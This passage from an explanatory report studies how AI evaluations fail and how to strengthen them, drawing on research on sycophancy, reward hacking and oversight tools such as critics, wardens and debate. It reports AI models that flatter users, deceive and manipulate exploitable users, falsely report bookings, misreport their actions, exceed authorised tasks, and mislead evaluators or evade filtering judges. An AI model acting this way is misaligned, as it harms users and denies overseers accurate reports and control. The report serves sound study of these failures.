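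Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' impressions, and launched the model because the users who tried it had responded well.

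The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI was concerned enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, and its A/B tests measured those ratings too, among other results. Even if the users in the test were different people, they shared the habits of judgement the model had learned to satisfy. The testers, by contrast, had a clearer idea of how the model was supposed to behave, and they judged that behaviour rather than whether an answer pleased them.

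OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Liang and colleagues' shop chatbot had the same problem because customers rated it before they knew how its advice would turn out. Willison (2025), a software developer, concludes in the commentary *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

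OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. It promised to consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Previously, it had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to block launches directly. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

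The case makes the testers look wiser than the evidence supports, because OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of earlier updates that also felt slightly off to somebody but turned out well. If testers have doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one were a weak warning.

### How OpenAI has applied the rule since

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But it did poorly on tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

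*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised tasks and one on reporting its actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). OpenAI judged that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

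Test results therefore seem to have decided the matter, although people raised the concerns and made the final decision. It is unclear from Jain's explanation whether people or programs graded the evaluations. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise to let deception block a launch, even when a model is more capable than the one before. The promise to act on testers' impressions when the metrics look good is harder to keep, and this case didn't test it.

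### Code that passes its tests

Software development makes it easier to count how often human judgements differ from metrics. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives AI agents real problems from open-source projects and runs automated tests on the changes they propose. In those projects, a change also has to satisfy a maintainer, who decides whether to merge it into the main code.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents and 47 changes written by people that the projects had already merged. In an earlier, smaller comparison covering 18 tasks, METR's own staff had reviewed the code. This time the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

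The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes. METR therefore adjusted its results for the maintainers' strictness, so that an AI model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, which the tests were not designed to measure. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. They had one attempt at each problem and, unlike human developers, couldn't respond to a reviewer. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems, so its result shows more about the limits of the tests than about those of the agents.

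The maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes, which their projects had already accepted, so this figure is a rough measure of false alarms. With only 47 changes, the true rate could be from about 20% to 46%. Most of these objections were probably minor, because on average the maintainers thought the human changes were 90% of the way to acceptable. They were also working without the automated checks they normally use.

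Automated tests can also reject good work. The maintainers reviewed a small set of AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid changes for one of those problems. OpenAI says tests from open-source projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every correct solution. So when people and tests disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong.

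### When reviewers and metrics disagree

A reasonable rule is to stop a launch if the metrics are poor or the held-out reviewers object, and not to let either result override the other until somebody has explained the disagreement. If the reviewers object to a system with excellent metrics, the developers shouldn't average the two results. The search has been raising those metrics, so they would probably look good whether or not the objection was correct.

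If the reviewers are happy but the metrics are poor, the tests may be too strict, or the system may have become good at pleasing reviewers. The developers should examine the failed tests before dismissing them.

This rule delays good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose 100 updates pass every automated test, ten of them are bad, and reviewers object to 70% of the bad updates and, like METR's maintainers, to 32% of the good ones. The shop could block an update if one panel objects, or only if a second panel also objects. The table assumes the two panels make mistakes independently.

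| Rule | Bad updates blocked, out of 10 | Good updates blocked, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One panel's objection is enough | 7 | 29 |
| A second panel must also object | 5 | 9 |

With one panel, the shop blocks about four good updates for every bad one. That is better than ignoring the panel if launching a bad update does more than about four times as much harm as holding back a good one. With two panels, that threshold falls to about twice as much harm, but two more bad updates get through than with one.

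Choosing the stricter rule over the two-panel rule means blocking about 20 more good updates to stop those two bad ones. This makes sense only if a bad launch does more than about nine times as much harm as holding back a good update. That could easily be true of ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. It is less likely for a small change to the wording of the shop's greetings.

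A false alarm does less harm if developers treat an objection as a reason to investigate. If OpenAI had asked its testers for examples of what felt off, it might have been able to write a test for sycophancy before the launch. But once developers start training a model to pass such a test, the test is no longer held out. The revised model then needs reviewers who had no part in the earlier objection, so an organisation that releases updates often will need a steady supply of new reviewers.

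## Recognising a search that has learned to work on the evaluator

New reviewers offer little protection if a system has learned a trick that works on nearly everybody. The best-studied trick is to agree with what people already believe.

### How a taste for agreement becomes a habit

In 2023, a team led by Mrinank Sharma examined a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, which the AI company Anthropic had published. Evaluators were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and optimising for such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises this work and later studies. In one, models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In another, they supported either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose account they read.

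Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes this worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model sometimes agrees with it and sometimes corrects it. Training changes the share of answers that agree by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / m

where p is the original share that agree. The other three terms are averages of e^(βr), where r is an answer's reward and β is how hard the training optimises. The average is m₁ for agreeing answers, m₀ for correcting ones and m for all of them.

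If every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correcting one, a model that originally agreed 20% of the time will agree 40% of the time at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3. A model that started at 1% will reach 3% and 17% at the same values of β. Starting with a model that rarely agrees therefore reduces the problem but doesn't prevent it.

A reassuring result after light training may not hold under heavier training. Suppose correcting answers always earn 1 point, while 95% of agreeing answers earn nothing and the other 5% are so charming that they earn 4. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and light training (β = 0.5) reduces agreement from 20% to 17%. But agreement rises to 25% at β = 1 and 84% at β = 2, because heavier training increasingly favours the few charming answers.

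Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Agreement became more common on those questions as n grew in best-of-n, but less common on the rest, so optimising for approval often made the model more likely to correct the user.

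Evaluators might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, ratings should be most biased when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as the shop's customers do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but didn't test it. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it, which is one point in the first example above. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the model may learn to evade the detector.

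Sycophancy also affects what people intend to do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict gave them quality ratings 0.38 points higher than other people gave non-sycophantic replies. They were also 0.51 points more willing to return to the AI and 1.08 points more convinced that they were right, but 0.53 points less willing to repair the conflict. A developer who looked only at ratings and willingness to return would have preferred the sycophantic version.

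Real conversations show a similar conflict. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for any that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Severe potential for distortion was most common for beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, usually because Claude endorsed what the user already believed. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-ups than the baseline.

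These findings don't show that training on thumbs-ups would make such behaviour more common, since other things about those conversations may have pleased the users. Testing that requires training a model on approval and observing what it learns.

### Training on thumbs-ups from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the user in each conversation and rated the replies. The researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

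They chose four settings where they expected trouble.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking heroin before an important evening | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking | News that a booking had succeeded, when the booking system had failed out of sight | To report false bookings, or talk the user out of booking |
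| Advice | Conversations that went well after the user took a risk, such as skipping medication | To leave out the dangers, so that the user took the risk |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with support for political violence |

The original model behaved almost entirely properly, with some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme, although nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone.

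Realistically, not every user in the therapy setting would reward encouragement to do something harmful, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users exploitable and gave the model notes about each user's character from earlier conversations. The model learned to act harmfully with the exploitable users and properly with the others.

In one comparison, the model receives the same message twice from a cook called Mateo, who says he has been shouting at his assistant and snapping at his wife. When the notes describe him as independent, the model offers to help him find the causes of his anger. When they describe him as gullible, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

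In follow-up tests where half of the users were exploitable, the model could also learn to target arbitrary traits or to tell users apart by slight differences in their first messages. When the first messages had no such differences, it could wait for the user's second message, though in some of these tests it was a little worse at telling users apart.

### Why ratings and standard tests missed it

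Average ratings hide changes in a small group of users. Suppose ordinary users approve 70% of conversations throughout, while exploitable users, who make up 2% of the total, go from approving 40% to approving everything. Average approval rises from 69.4% to 70.6%, which looks like a modest improvement. Reading a random sample of 100 conversations may not help either, since there is a 13% chance that it includes no exploitable users.

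Standard tests missed the behaviour because they don't include the notes that trigger it. On one sycophancy test, where a higher score is worse, the original model scored 0.14 and the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored 0.13. The model that had learned to lie about bookings also scored 0.14, because the test doesn't involve bookings.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But the sycophancy score improved to 0.06, so a developer who relied on that test would have concluded that the problem was solved.

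Filtering the training data with an AI judge worked better, but not reliably. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it classified as harmful, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. No approach was clearly best across the settings.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from learning to claim false successes, but the model learned a subtler way to manipulate users. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and said that reading subtitles might be tiring. When the booking system failed, the original model told the user there was a technical problem. The model trained without filtering invented event details and a price. The model trained with filtering agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying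 a short film before buying a pass. That reply sounds considerate, but it hides the failure and makes the user less likely to ask for the booking again.

The judge usually detected harm in the therapy and politics settings. It did much worse with bookings and advice, where a harmful answer may simply raise a reasonable doubt at a convenient moment. Even in the first two settings, models learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge had not filtered out.

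These results depend on simulated users that the researchers designed to reward harm, so they don't measure how many real people would do so. But they show that a small number could be enough if the model can identify them. Paid evaluators are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, though it can still learn whatever works on evaluators in general.

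### Do real evaluators fall for it?

Wen and colleagues had models answer questions about long passages and write short programs, then asked people to judge whether the results were correct. The 35 people who judged answers about the passages had three minutes for each and could see the passage. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. None of the judges knew whether the work came from the original model or the one trained with RLHF.

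Each reading model was trained on scores from one of two reward models, either one built for this task or a general one based on people's choices between chatbots. For programming, the score was whether a program passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. The table gives the results before and after training.

| Result | Reading, task-specific score | Reading, general score | Programming |
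|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Miss rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The miss rate (the share of wrong outputs that people approved) rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading with the task-specific score, and by 18.3 points for programming. After training on the task-specific score, people judging the reading answers were less accurate than random guessing.

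The evaluators kept trying. They used the full three minutes to read answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540 for the other model's. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers with irrelevant evidence, or began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. It supported one wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote programs that were hard to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

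### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for this experiment and found that the reading models had almost none of the information they needed. Carroll had also worked on the experiments with simulated users, and the three had originally planned to build on Wen and colleagues' results.

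The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the code cut the text given to the model to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer, and for about 86% to 88% of questions it was not. Each question had two options, so guessing alone would be right about half the time. A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would be right only about 57% of the time, which left correctness almost no room to rise.

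The reward model had even less information. It saw the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the critics reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. With its answer effectively fixed, the model could raise its reward only by improving the argument.

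The critics then repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the general score. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and had it explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the score during training, from 49% to 72%, though the training curves in their appendix show a rise from 36% to 70%.

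To find out how much the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and removed the text again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows that the text was essential to the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the score rose while accuracy fell slightly, did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain that pattern, although they say at one point that it does.

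The repair also leaves a gap. The critics counted a run as a failure only if the score rose and accuracy fell, but Wen and colleagues were concerned with approval that rises while accuracy stays the same. Only people can show whether a model has become more convincing, and the critics didn't repeat the human study. They also didn't rerun the task-specific reading experiment or the programming one, and their computing budget allowed only one run at a time.

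Wen and colleagues told them that withholding the story was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long texts either. This is partly right, since a person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. But the paper didn't mention that the reward model had no story, and it presented the training as standard practice. A developer would normally want to fix both problems before training.

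The programming experiment has milder problems. Its code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would be harder to read even if training hadn't favoured misleading people. The limit doesn't explain as easily why wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests, but training on two simple tests is an obvious way to get programs that pass simple tests and fail harder ones.

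### What the evidence supports

The measurements of people still stand. Skilled, paid and attentive evaluators approved far more wrong outputs from these trained models than from the originals.

The reading experiments no longer support the broader claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. They show what happened when a model couldn't find the answer and its score didn't reflect whether an answer was correct. The repaired experiment suggests that training can favour the truth when the evidence is available to both the model and the scorer. The programming result is better evidence of misleading behaviour under a plausible score, but it comes from one small model and ten evaluators, and nobody has repeated it with the cuts removed.

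Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. They have doubts about paid evaluators and about how often the incentive has any effect. For someone setting up a check, the first thing to establish is whether the system could have given an honest answer, and whether the score could have reflected that the answer was honest.

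### Finding out what the ratings reward

Reading a trained model's reasoning may not reveal manipulation. When Williams and colleagues let their models reason in private, most of the reasoning consisted of excuses for whatever the training had rewarded, with only some signs of deliberate strategy. Detectors that examine a model's internal activity can also fail. Wen and colleagues tested one that had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was hardly better than guessing on their own trained model.

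*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, November 2026) tried a search whose results people can read. The method leaves the model unchanged and searches over its written instructions. One language model performs the task, and another looks at the scores and proposes better instructions. The search keeps the proposals that raise the score and builds on them.

One of their tests was based on the therapy experiment. Simulated users asked whether a delusion was true, such as the belief that new streetlights were watching them. A note about an earlier conversation showed whether the user trusted AI blindly or tended to check its advice. The score rewarded sensible answers to sceptical users and agreement with trusting ones.

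The highest-scoring instructions described the scheme openly. They told the model to look through the user's history for signs of blind trust, tell trusting users that their intuition was correct, and never cast doubt on their beliefs. The model was to tell sceptical users that there was no evidence for their beliefs and recommend that they see a professional. With these instructions, the model agreed with the delusions of trusting users 92% of the time. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the same score rarely explained in their reasoning why they corrected some users and not others.

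Readable instructions are also easy to edit. The researchers had a language model delete the parts about exploiting users, as a human editor might. The answers then agreed less with delusions and improved in quality. The score fell, as expected when the score is faulty.

Biddulph and Carroll built a score that rewarded manipulation, so this isn't evidence that manipulation arises by accident. For the highest-scoring instructions, they also asked the search to look for exploits and showed it answers from a model already trained on the score. The method is more useful for diagnosis. Before training on customers' ratings, the shop could search for instructions that raise those ratings and read them. Instructions to claim 8K whenever the customer sounds unsure would be a clear warning. Harmless-looking instructions would be weaker evidence of safety, since in two of the three tests no set of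 instructions matched reinforcement learning, and a few sets produced bad behaviour without describing it.

### Signs to look for

A rise in approval is suspicious if outcomes haven't improved. Outcomes have to be measured separately from approval, for example by counting returned televisions or checking the hotel's own list of bookings, and the sample has to be large enough. If about half of all conversations turn out well, comparing 250 from before a change with 250 from after it can easily miss a difference of less than nine percentage points. With 2,500 of each, that figure falls to about three points.

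Approval can also rise for innocent reasons, such as the chatbot becoming faster or more polite. It helps to look at approval separately for outputs that experts found to be right and those they found to be wrong. Politeness should raise approval of both. If most of the increase comes from wrong outputs, the system has probably become better at hiding its mistakes.

To find behaviour that depends on the type of user, testers can send the same request twice with different histories attached, as in Mateo's case. Suppose a chatbot misleads 30% of trusting customers, who make up 2% of all customers, and is honest with everyone else. A reviewer would have to read about 500 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one misleading answer. Nine matched pairs would give about the same chance.

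The pairs have to differ in a trait that the system responds to, and testers may not guess which one. The pairs should also include longer conversations, since some systems can't identify an exploitable user until the second message. The answers can reasonably differ in tone, because a beginner may need a gentler explanation than an engineer, but a difference in the facts is much harder to justify.

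Invented evidence is relatively easy to detect. A program can check whether a quotation appears in the source, and the reward model in the repaired reading experiment received the results of such a check. Wen and colleagues also found real quotations chosen to mislead, which the program won't catch. To catch those, somebody has to read the surrounding text and look for contrary evidence. Outputs that become steadily harder to check are also a concern, even if none contains a false statement.

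If people have learned something since they first rated an output, a lower rating on later review is a strong sign that the search has learned to work on the evaluator. The buyers in Liang and colleagues' shop had learned something in this way. Sharma and colleagues found that some users immediately regretted sending partners or relatives messages written by Claude, saying things such as "it wasn't me". But most users who had come to believe conspiracies or other distorted accounts with Claude's encouragement expressed no regret, because they still believed them.

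A later rating can also miss the subtler behaviour that filtering produced. The customer who was talked out of the film festival may never learn that the booking system was down and remember the advice as thoughtful. To catch that case, a reviewer has to start from the booking failures and read what the customer was told after each one.

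## Giving the evaluator help

Reading what a chatbot told each customer after a failed booking is slow, and another AI could do much of it. Researchers have tried AI critics that point out flaws, advisers that watch a conversation and warn the person in it, and debates in which two AIs argue opposite sides. All three methods assume that people can recognise a flaw they couldn't have found themselves.

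### Critics

A reviewer at the shop might overlook one false claim about 8K in a long conversation. If a critic points to the sentence, the reviewer can look up the television in the table of features.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles, then asked people to find as many flaws in the summaries as they could. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, in roughly the same time.

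Some of those extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries and describe the flaw they had hidden in each. Evaluators found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The summary writers considered 73% of the unaided criticisms valid, and 71% of the aided ones. The help therefore led evaluators to find more real flaws, but even with it they missed the hidden flaw more often than they found it.

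The model also didn't express everything it could detect. Its overall quality judgements picked the better of two summaries more accurately than its written criticisms did, and larger models didn't close this gap. A critic finding no flaws is weak evidence that an output is sound.

OpenAI applied the method to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug, and then rank several critiques of the code. Knowing about a real bug helped them tell useful critiques from merely plausible ones. CriticGPT, the model trained on these rankings, caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

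CriticGPT's critiques also contained more invented bugs than the contractors' did. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more false claims and quibbles. The researchers could adjust this balance, but they didn't know which setting would help evaluators most. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's unedited critiques.

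The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference comes from the critic's choice of answers to send back, which is useful in itself. But the critiques may also have convinced some reviewers too easily.

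Flaws invented by a critic cause the most trouble when most outputs are good, because false alarms can then outnumber correct objections, as they did when the shop's panel reviewed updates. The panel can check an objection about resolution in seconds, so even a critic that is usually wrong may be worth having. But an objection to a subtle argument may take as long to check as the argument itself.

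Current models may object too readily. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models reviewed flawed claims and always produced some criticism. A researcher checked a sample of 100 reviews by hand and found that 56 raised concerns but missed the actual flaw.

Some newer experiments give evaluators suggested answers instead of criticisms. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. People got 28.4% right on their own and 38.3% right when they saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. The model alone got 37.7% right. Seeing the model's answers improved people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

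Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones and ask people about the parts it was unsure of. This helped with looking up facts and understanding long passages, but not with detecting deception. The researchers suspect the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Someone who wants help spotting manipulation may have to ask for that specifically.

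### A private adviser

A critic that reviews finished conversations comes too late to help a customer whom a chatbot has already persuaded. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested an adviser that works during the conversation. Their "warden" is a second language model that reads each message and can send the person a private note. It can't read the first model's private reasoning or block its messages, and the person still makes the decision.

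The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before the experiment. Each of 120 people made four decisions while talking to an AI: which candidate to hire, what file access to give a coding agent, which plan to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden aim, such as getting the person to choose the weaker candidate. Some participants had a warden, a model weaker than the AI it watched.

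The AI with a hidden aim got its way in 65.4% of cases without a warden and 30.4% with one. Some people would have made the same choice anyway, so the first figure overstates how many the AI persuaded, but the difference between the groups is still good evidence that the warden helped.

| Decision | Fall in the hidden aim's success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Investment | 45 |
| File access | 39 |
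| Board presentation | 38 |
| Hiring | 19 (not statistically significant) |

When the AI had no hidden aim, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often on average than people without one. In the hiring task, the warden flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it sometimes flagged good advice about expected returns as manipulation. Its false alarms about file access seem less harmful, because people usually offered the coding agent a narrower alternative, such as uploading a single file.

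Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulation is. By these figures, it prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and spoils about nine good ones in every 100 honest conversations. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when at least 20% of conversations are manipulative. If giving in to manipulation is ten times as bad as spoiling a good decision, that threshold falls to 2.4%. A warden therefore makes more sense for someone giving an agent access to all their files than for someone choosing between two similar televisions.

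Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of conversations in which language models played the people, covering 14 kinds of decision. The warden reduced the hidden aim's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also lowered the rate of good decisions by 14.8 percentage points when the assistant was honest. A weak warden, no more capable than the simulated person, reduced the hidden aim's success rate to 13.5%, compared with 10.8% for a warden as capable as the manipulator, so most of the protection didn't require a powerful model.

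The warden seems to protect people better when it can explain its concerns. In simulations where it could send only a fixed warning that the conversation was risky, the manipulator succeeded 23 percentage points more often. But in most of the tasks, the simulated people followed the warden's advice more closely than real people did, so this result needs testing with real people.

Nobody trained the manipulator to evade the warden. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector was also very effective until they trained an agent against it. If a company trained its chatbot on sales made while a warden was present, it might get a chatbot whose manipulation wardens don't detect.

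### Debate

The honest assistants in the warden study couldn't answer the warden's accusations. Debate gives both sides a chance to reply. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for different answers while a person judges which is right. Developers could then train the AIs to win. The hope is that this would teach them to be honest. It should be harder to defend a lie than to expose one, since the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it.

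*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a computer program and another objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a single step, which uses a software library, and the disagreement then depends on which version of the library is installed. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

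Narrowing a dispute this way can be very efficient. If an argument has 1,024 steps and each exchange halves the part in dispute, ten exchanges leave a single step for the person to judge.

But the honest debater has to know where the mistake is. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into 100 steps, one of them false, so that neither side can tell which one. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, it will be a true one 99% of the time, and the liar will win. Letting the honest debater win by insisting that there is a mistake somewhere doesn't help, because the same objection would defeat long arguments that are correct. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in debate experiments as early as 2020.

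Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to give the debaters different jobs. A prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then has to pick a claim and argue that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The two debate that claim in the same way until they reach a question small enough for a person to answer.

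In the example with 100 steps, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being correct. The prover can't reliably show that any particular estimate is wrong, because it doesn't know which step is false either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation than the prover.

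But an honest prover with 100 true steps can face the same 37%. The method therefore accepts only stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions would survive small changes in the probabilities. An argument for a program that rests on many overlapping tests might be stable, while a long series of steps that are all essential might not be. The method rejects a true claim if the prover can't find a stable argument for it.

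Three of the researchers found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and corrected it by changing the definition of stability. The corrected version, dated July 2026, still treats people's answers to the smallest questions as the standard of truth. It can't show whether people give better answers after listening to a debate.

### Debates with human judges

The largest recent experiment suggests that they do, but only somewhat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of each group to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

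Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one of the statements and people could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Guessing would be right half the time, and only about 90 people judged the debates in this comparison, so we can't be confident that they did better than chance after the debate. The debates corrected some false beliefs but didn't make the judges reliable.

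Combining several people's verdicts by majority vote helped more, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving confident people more weight raised it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI reduced it by 1.3%. However, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found no improvement when people checking facts saw one AI argument for each side. Neither side could reply, so this version lacked the part of debate that is supposed to expose lies.

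Debaters can also sway judges with rhetorical tricks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test in which 369 people judged debates about detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks shifted verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Only about 30% of judges identified which side was using one.

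Judges were also right more often when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when that debater spoke second (41%). Organisers can balance this by showing the debate in both orders to different judges. Rhetorical tricks are harder to remove, but judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. Requiring judges to name the evidence that decided their verdict might make them more accurate, but nobody has tested this.

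Liu and colleagues told the debaters which tricks to use and kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge. Their results therefore don't show how often debaters would discover such tricks through training.

### When the helper learns to persuade

Some evidence on that comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). They trained a model to solve maths problems while a weaker AI judged its solutions. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In another, it also saw an objection from a critic, the same model trained to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong.

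Without the critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, the judge kept roughly its original accuracy for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then stayed close to that level instead of declining. Training with a program that checked the answers reached 77.3%.

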